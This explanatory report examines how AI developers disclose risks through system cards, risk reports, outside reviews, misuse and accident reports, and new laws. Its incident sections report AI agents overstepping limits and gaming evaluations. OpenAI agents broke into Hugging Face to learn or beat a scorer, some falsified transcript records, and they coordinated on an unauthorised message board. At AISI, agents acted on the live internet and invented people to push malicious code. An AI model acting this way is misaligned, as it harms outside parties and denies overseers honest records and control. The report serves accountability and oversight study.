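This dependence on the developer grows as models become too capable for the available tests to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. Three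 months later, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

### Late cards, missing cards and models without cards

In 2025 the disputes were about whether companies published cards at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later, on 16 April. Google said the first version was experimental and the card would follow when the model became generally available. But people could already use the model, and the White House pledge on public reports makes no exception for experimental releases.

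OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Whether this broke the White House pledge depends on how one reads its phrase "current industry frontier". GPT-4.1 was beyond the frontier of July 2023, when the pledge was made, but stronger models were already available when it came out.

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally published cards with their main new models, although Google substantially updated Deep Think without one. The larger gap now concerns models that companies use only internally, which may never get a card because cards normally accompany releases.

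Anthropic disclosed a model it calls Model 2 in August 2026 and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2, and it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

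Leaving out internal models can distort outsiders' view of the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

A broader measure suggests that developers became less open in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. The index also gives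 points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is safe.

### What a risk report has to cover

Risk reports provide some of the information that system cards leave out. Anthropic published a forerunner of these reports, about its safeguards, in May 2025, then a trial report in October on the danger from misaligned models. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of such models contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) reviewed the report and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

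Anthropic made risk reports a regular requirement when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current in December, it must publish one every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication.

The report must cover every publicly available model, as well as internal models that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically counts as one of these internal models. If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model poses such increased risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that conclusion. Its staff may have been using the model for some time by then.

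In a risk report, Anthropic must describe the evidence about its models, the protections in place and the remaining risk for each threat. It must then judge the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, which system cards usually don't do. Anthropic must also report any goals it missed in its safety roadmap and noteworthy cases in which its protections differed from those described in the previous report. These disclosures are especially useful for judging compliance, because readers can check each report against the one before it.

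Anthropic may redact material for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to avoid helping people cause harm. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version cannot meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. In practice, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff.

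Because Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, it also largely decides whether an outsider must check that decision. Williams and Freund criticise the conditions for requiring outside review as narrow. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews, so it is treating the practice as an experiment. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help such organisations develop by promising to work with them.

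### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

The second regular report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and covered the situation as of 15 July. Its most serious disclosure was that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to the contractor platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the bioweapon filters' blocking and logging, so finding the affected traffic later required searching the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without checks that would have stopped even a relatively unskilled attacker.

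Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts and flag those that were high risk. It flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the red-teaming group, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring about the 62, but if 20 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 18% of the time. The result also depends on how well Sonnet 5 identified dangerous transcripts.

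Anthropic published its first regular report in February, while the classifiers were still off, and had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. In August the company changed its February rating from "very low" to "low" and wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. Readers of the February report could not have spotted the mistake, because Anthropic had not thought to check the platforms.

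Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The incidents also gave critics a reason to doubt Anthropic's evidence, which relied partly on the argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz replied that the company had not noticed its models breaking into real websites until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

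Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, it wrote that the section on misalignment was candid and largely faithful, but "more reassuring than the full record supports" in one place. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them in the report without fully addressing them.

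This review gave readers information they would not otherwise have had, including that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk level. But the section it covered was about whether models like Mythos 5 can be trusted, so it cannot replace a review by people outside the company.

### What METR agreed with, disputed and could not see

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in more detail. METR (2026) agreed with the February report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic had not shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research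 before fully automating it.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risks from automated R&D because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), in a version updated to account for expected corrections, still found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

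METR reviewed two sections of the August report under different terms. The policy did not require either review, because Anthropic did not consider its models highly capable. The table compares the two reviews with the one the policy requires for models that Anthropic does consider highly capable.

| | Compulsory review under the policy | METR's October review, on misalignment | METR's November review, on automated research |
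|---|---|---|---|
| Material shared | The whole report, redacted only for legal reasons | The internal report alone | The private report and extensive internal data |
| Anthropic's power over the published review | Reviewer must keep confidential information secret | Could veto or redact it, but did neither | Could redact non-public information |
| Timing | Requested within 30 days of receiving the report | 67 days after the public report | 83 days after the public report |

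The veto Anthropic held in October seriously limited METR's independence, even though Anthropic did not use it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic checked the text and that they expect different terms in future.

The more important disagreement in the November review was over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less certain in the private report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and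 suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

The difference matters because a doubling of the pace of progress is central to the threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. If they had, they would have counted as highly capable, and extensive enough redactions would have made an outside review compulsory. METR could raise this possibility only because Anthropic had voluntarily shown it the private figures.

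For this review, METR drew on a larger investigation in which it spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

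The public could see even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. But readers must now trust METR instead of Anthropic on whether the estimate is right. That is an improvement, because METR had less to gain from a reassuring answer and was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

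### Reports covering other developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might operate outside their developers' control. METR wrote the report itself and says that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. The same assessor therefore looked at four competitors over the same month, which a company's own report cannot offer.

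OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, and the company's system cards summarise some of the results. Williams and Freund compared companies in early 2026 and found that no other frontier developer gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. Some laws now require related reports, so these differences may shrink.

### The case for publishing

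Several known failures came to light through companies' own documents. xAI published the test result that exceeded its limit on lying, and OpenAI disclosed in a system card that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards that critics believed the company had promised. Anthropic's disclosure about the contractor platforms is another example. Without these documents, a watchdog would have needed a leak or access to the company's systems to discover the failures.

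Regular publication also makes changes easier to notice. In May Anthropic changed its threshold for biological weapons risk from significant help to the ability to replace scarce experts. In August it acknowledged that its models might significantly help people trying to develop new biological weapons, but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. Readers needed both versions of the policy and the assessment to see that the new wording might have affected the result, and Anthropic had published all three.

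Companies can learn from each other's disclosures. OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test, and Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three incidents Anthropic had found by 30 July. Anthropic said it disclosed the gap on its contractor platforms in the hope that other developers would check for the same fault. By the time The Next Web covered the report, no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards.

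Writing a report can also help the company. Anthropic found that its 2025 safeguards report helped it understand the risks. A report that outsiders will read also gives staff a reason to correct careless claims. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that it had red-teamed one important part of its monitoring system, not the whole system, as readers might have thought.

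Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be worthwhile but changed his mind after reading the August edition. He found many of its arguments unconvincing but had not expected Anthropic to reveal so many mistakes. He approved on the assumption that the company was not silently leaving out the worst ones, which readers of the public version cannot check.

### The case against relying on it

Timing greatly limits what disclosure can achieve. METR published its review of automated research 113 days after the date the August report covered, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. The review could influence the next report, but it came too late to affect the decisions it examined. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before its board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this. Reviewers could then change the board's mind, though the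 company might already be using the models internally.

A company that writes its own report also decides which questions to ask. METR could criticise the staff survey in February because Anthropic had included it, but METR's review covered only automated research, so it had no reason to examine the contractor platforms. Even a careful reviewer of the report may miss a danger that the company has not noticed. To find it, the reviewer would need to inspect the systems and choose some of the tests.

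Companies may also learn that disclosing problems brings them trouble. After Anthropic disclosed its three incidents, members of Congress demanded more information, and in a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office they called its unwillingness to provide it "deeply concerning". They had fair grounds for pressing the company, which by its own account had missed the earliest incident for about three months. They also complained that it had disclosed too little. But a competitor that had never searched its records would not have received such a letter, so the pressure falls mainly on companies that look for problems and report them.

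This disadvantage would be smaller if every developer had to make the same disclosures, or if critics distinguished between a company that reports its own fault and one that hides it. Neither change would help much if companies responded by writing longer reports with fewer admissions. At 186 pages, the August report was already hard for most readers to assess.

Publishing a risk does not reduce it. Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings in August, but a higher rating does not by itself require the company to act. In most cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to continue, so the same finding could lead to a delay, stronger protections or no change.

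## Reports published after misuse or an accident

Outsiders have little evidence they can use to check a company's forecast of how dangerous its model is. They have more after misuse or an accident, because victims, other companies and sometimes the public hold part of the evidence. Developers publish threat reports about customers whose misuse they have found and stopped. In 2026 they also began to publish reports on accidents in which their models attacked real systems without being asked to.

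The joint commitments require little reporting after misuse or an accident. The White House signatories promised to share information about attempts to bypass their safeguards, but they did not agree to a deadline, a format or a duty to tell the public. In most cases the company decides what to publish and when.

### A hacking campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets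 and approved the main steps.

Anthropic said little about how it noticed the campaign, except that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and some affected organisations. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign. The delay mattered little to victims Anthropic had already warned, but any it had missed would have learned nothing in the meantime.

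A victim of the Chinese hacking campaign could have done little with Anthropic's report on it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements.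 Private sharing is useful, but it leaves out organisations without such an agreement, and outside researchers could not use the indicators to test Anthropic's account.

Readers also had trouble judging how much the AI had contributed. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had stepped in. Klein gave CyberScoop some of this detail, saying that people had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and had reviewed its results before the attack moved to the next stage. He thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. These details are compatible with the 80–90% estimate, which covers only tactical work, but someone who read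 only the headline would probably have imagined far less human effort.

The House Homeland Security Committee commended Anthropic for the disclosure and asked its chief executive to testify, CyberScoop reported. Logan Graham, the head of the company's Frontier Red Team, appeared at a hearing in December, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2025). Members of Congress were much harsher the following summer, after Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, perhaps because foreign hackers were to blame in the first case.

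### Russian and Iranian influence operations

Outsiders could confirm more of OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026, because influence operations leave public traces. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two campaigns whose accounts OpenAI had banned. The Russian operators forged documents that they presented as leaks and ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

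The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and so described much of the campaign to OpenAI. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut helped get them caught. It is less clear how quickly OpenAI acted. The earliest Iranian article it identified dates from July 2025, 15 months before the report, and the latest from October 2026. OpenAI may have discovered the operation at any point in between.

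Progress reports written to impress a boss are poor evidence of success, and OpenAI found that the Russians had taken credit for events they did not cause. But some of their claims could be checked, including that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera. The press coverage confirms that the event took place, but not that Russians arranged it.

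OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the fake journalists, but reporters found some of them. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in the Middle East Monitor, which later removed their author pages. Outsiders had also been able to check an operation that OpenAI exposed in August. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, reported in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the operation's apparent centre, the International Burke Institute, listed at least three current or former CFR experts, none of whom had heard of it.

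The October report is weakest on who was responsible. OpenAI thought the Iranian campaign looked like the work of a commercial operator but could not identify the operator. It suggested that the Russian campaign had links to a successor of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin's network but did not formally attribute it to anyone.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had to investigate its own conduct after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

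| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff open an incident and repair the affected system |
| 8 July | Agents in a restarted cybersecurity test set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
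| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to their role at Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

OpenAI went public only two days after the alert. But its staff had seen warning signs about eight weeks earlier, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of these signs. The public first heard of the intrusion from Hugging Face, so the attack would have been known even if OpenAI had said nothing, though perhaps not who was behind it.

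OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI also let METR investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report, which neither METR nor Redwood had seen.

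| | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Its own staff, systems and records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers |
| Period | May to 19 July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Why agents attacked | Mainly to cheat by finding solutions | Mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked |
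| Tampering with records | Not among its four main patterns of misbehaviour | At least 20% of agents were interested; about 7% of transcripts contained falsified actions |
| Remedies | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, faster escalation | Outside its remit |

METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible.

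The two accounts agree on much else, including that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and that the cause was tasks the agents could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The difference over motive is partly one of emphasis, since OpenAI also describes agents that continued the attack because they were worried about the scorer. It still matters for the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them and wanted to make their success look legitimate. OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they feared, so they gained nothing from the attack.

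METR's finding about falsified transcripts also affects future investigations, because investigators depend on these records. The falsified actions METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no sign that agents had used the method to hide anything important, but it could not rule out that it had missed subtler changes.

METR also had less freedom than an official accident investigator would want. OpenAI set the dates and could redact any non-public information, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. The agreed questions did not cover whether the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR could not run the main model. It had so much text to read that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and it could not rule out that Sol had misled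 it.

METR also disclosed that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI was not obliged to cooperate further, but it twice invited them back and supplied fuller data after they pointed out gaps.

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and now requires monitoring of every training run or test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the incident closely, so it is weaker evidence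 that the monitoring would catch a different kind of accident.

### An accident at the UK AI Security Institute

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models it was testing had also targeted real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

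The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. The public knew by 4 August, when Axios published *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, where most of the activity took place, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted.

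AISI accepted much of the blame. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, as was common in such tests, and it had not reconsidered the risk soon enough as models improved. Some tasks were misconfigured, so the agent treated them as impossible to solve within the rules when they were not. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the right instructions. AISI has promised live monitoring, tighter control of internet access and better checks that tasks can be solved. It also planned an independent review by METR.

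Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos (21%) and one of 35 with Sol (3%). A developer would have good reason to play down this comparison, but AISI published the figures needed to calculate it. However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The difference between the models may therefore be smaller than it looks.

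### Sexualised images made with Grok

From late December 2025, users asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in underwear, bikinis or less. Grok was still posting the results publicly on X in January 2026, so people could see the misuse without a company report. Journalists, campaigners and the people in the photographs raised the alarm.

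X first warned that it would act against users who made illegal content. On 9 January it limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, who could still make such images. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer let any user, including subscribers, edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented.

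Regulators acted at about the same time. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general announced one into xAI on 14 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. The strongest restriction came after two countries had blocked the product and others had begun investigations. The timing doesn't prove that regulators prompted the restriction, since X also faced public anger, but xAI's own safeguards had not prevented the harm.

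The best-known estimate of the scale also came from outside the company. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had earlier sued, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure for children would correspond to only about 100 images in the sample, so it is much less precise than the overall figure. The group did not examine the prompts, so it could not tell how many images were altered photographs of real people, which xAI was far better placed to determine.

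Outsiders learned of this case because the images were public. If Grok had delivered them only in private chats, outsiders would have depended on victims finding the images or on xAI reporting the problem.

### Why the number of reported cases misleads

A case enters a company's count only if the company detects it and then decides to publish it. The number of published cases is therefore

number of misuse cases × share detected × share published.

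Suppose two developers have the following record in a year.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual misuse campaigns | 1,000 | 200 |
| Detected | 5%, or 50 | 50%, or 100 |
| Published | 20% of those, or 10 | 80% of those, or 80 |

Company B reports eight times as many cases as Company A, although it actually had only a fifth as many. Comparing one company's totals over time has the same problem. If misuse halved while the company's detection rate tripled, the number of published cases would rise by 50%.

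Counts also depend on the unit. AISI's accident could count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 labelled groups for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report and one for its November 2025 report, but the earlier report covered a single campaign, so the difference doesn't show whether misuse grew.

Some misuse is hard for any one company to see in full because the group behind it uses several developers' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of such groups. Two companies might each report the same group, or each might see too little to become suspicious.

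Cases that outsiders find independently can help estimate how many companies miss. In June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io came across the working files of hackers using Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek against government and financial systems. According to its report, *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), Hunt.io warned the affected organisations and national response teams on 6 July and waited seven days before publishing. If outsiders found 20 such campaigns and a developer could show it had already detected five of them, its detection rate would be roughly 25%, provided the 20 were typical. No developer routinely publishes this rate, though it would be more informative than another total of detected cases.

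### What the reports have achieved

Threat reports describe real enforcement. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the accounts they had linked to the campaigns. Anthropic also warned some of the targets and improved its cyber classifiers. A ban may only interrupt an operation, but the operators still lose time.

The accident reports led to repairs outside the company that had the accident. OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw in third-party software, and OpenAI reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for break-ins by its own models. AISI is checking its past tests for similar behaviour. These results are stronger than those demonstrated for most voluntary commitments, because people can point to a particular fault found or fixed as a result of a report.

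### Aviation and computer security

Other fields learn from accidents without leaving the decision to report to whoever was responsible.

| | Aviation | Computer security | Voluntary AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Operators must report accidents and serious incidents | Many laws require organisations to report serious breaches | The company decides |
| Investigator | An independent public body | The victim, specialists it hires or the authorities | The company, or outsiders it invites |
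| Protection for those who report | Confidential channels and limited immunity from penalties | Many companies promise not to sue researchers who report flaws responsibly | No common protection for companies |
| Common standards | Shared definitions, and accident rates per flight | Shared identifiers and severity scores for flaws | No shared format or rate |

Aviation and AI investigations differ most clearly in the investigator's powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a crash without being invited, demand records and decide which questions to ask. An aircraft's manufacturer may help with the technical work, but the board writes the conclusions. METR needed an invitation to investigate, and OpenAI decided which weeks METR could examine.

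American pilots can also send NASA confidential reports of mistakes that caused no accident. NASA has no power to punish the pilots, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. AI companies have no equivalent protection when they report their own faults.

Computer security offers a closer model for misuse. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. It has added the campaign Anthropic reported, so defenders can compare the methods used with those of other groups. Security firms routinely publish indicators of compromise, which are signs that a system may have been breached. AI developers could adopt both practices for hacking cases now. Accidents caused by models fit these formats less well, because investigators also need to know what the model had been asked to do, what it was allowed to do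 and why it went further.

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With a log, investigators could study cases that nobody had thought worth publishing. Keeping a log would not by itself require a company to share it, although some laws now require reports of certain serious incidents.

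AI reporting can't copy aviation completely. A plane crash is hard to hide, but a spy tries to leave no trace, and publishing too early may reveal to the spy what investigators know. These differences are a good reason to delay some details or share them privately first, but a much weaker reason to let each company decide whether to tell an independent investigator about the case at all.

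## Laws, auditors and joint agreements as outside checks

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have taken some of these decisions away from the companies, mostly by attaching legal duties to the companies' existing safety frameworks. Others have proposed outside auditors, an industry standards body and joint limits on how capable models may become. None of these measures addresses every weakness that critics name. For example, a law may penalize a company for ignoring its framework but still let the company write one that is easy to comply with.

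### Legal duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids misleading statements about how a company follows its framework.

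New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is formally voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories to the code's safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, and normally have independent outside evaluators assess the model. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

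| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general, with a new oversight office | The AI Office, under the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

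Companies still write the frameworks in all three places. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better laws.

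A law like California's SB 53 works best against a company that doesn't do what it said it would. xAI broke only a promise when it missed the deadline for its framework in 2025, but a large developer with no framework would now be breaking California law. SB 53 does much less to stop companies from rewriting their commitments, because a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law prohibits secret changes, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from openly dropping its pledge to pause.

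California's fines are also very small for companies of this size. If delaying a release costs $50 million a day, as in the earlier example, the maximum fine equals less than half an hour of delay. The EU's fines could change a company's calculations, since 3% of $20 billion in revenue is $600 million. But the AI Office gained the power to impose them only in August 2026.

### How California has used its laws

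California says OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI accident of 2026, did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in would have had a better chance of qualifying under SB 1047, which covered a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

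OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Three weeks later, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of a new violation, saying it had not published the risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, for its latest models (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the state agreed, the case would show whether SB 53 can make a company keep its own commitments.

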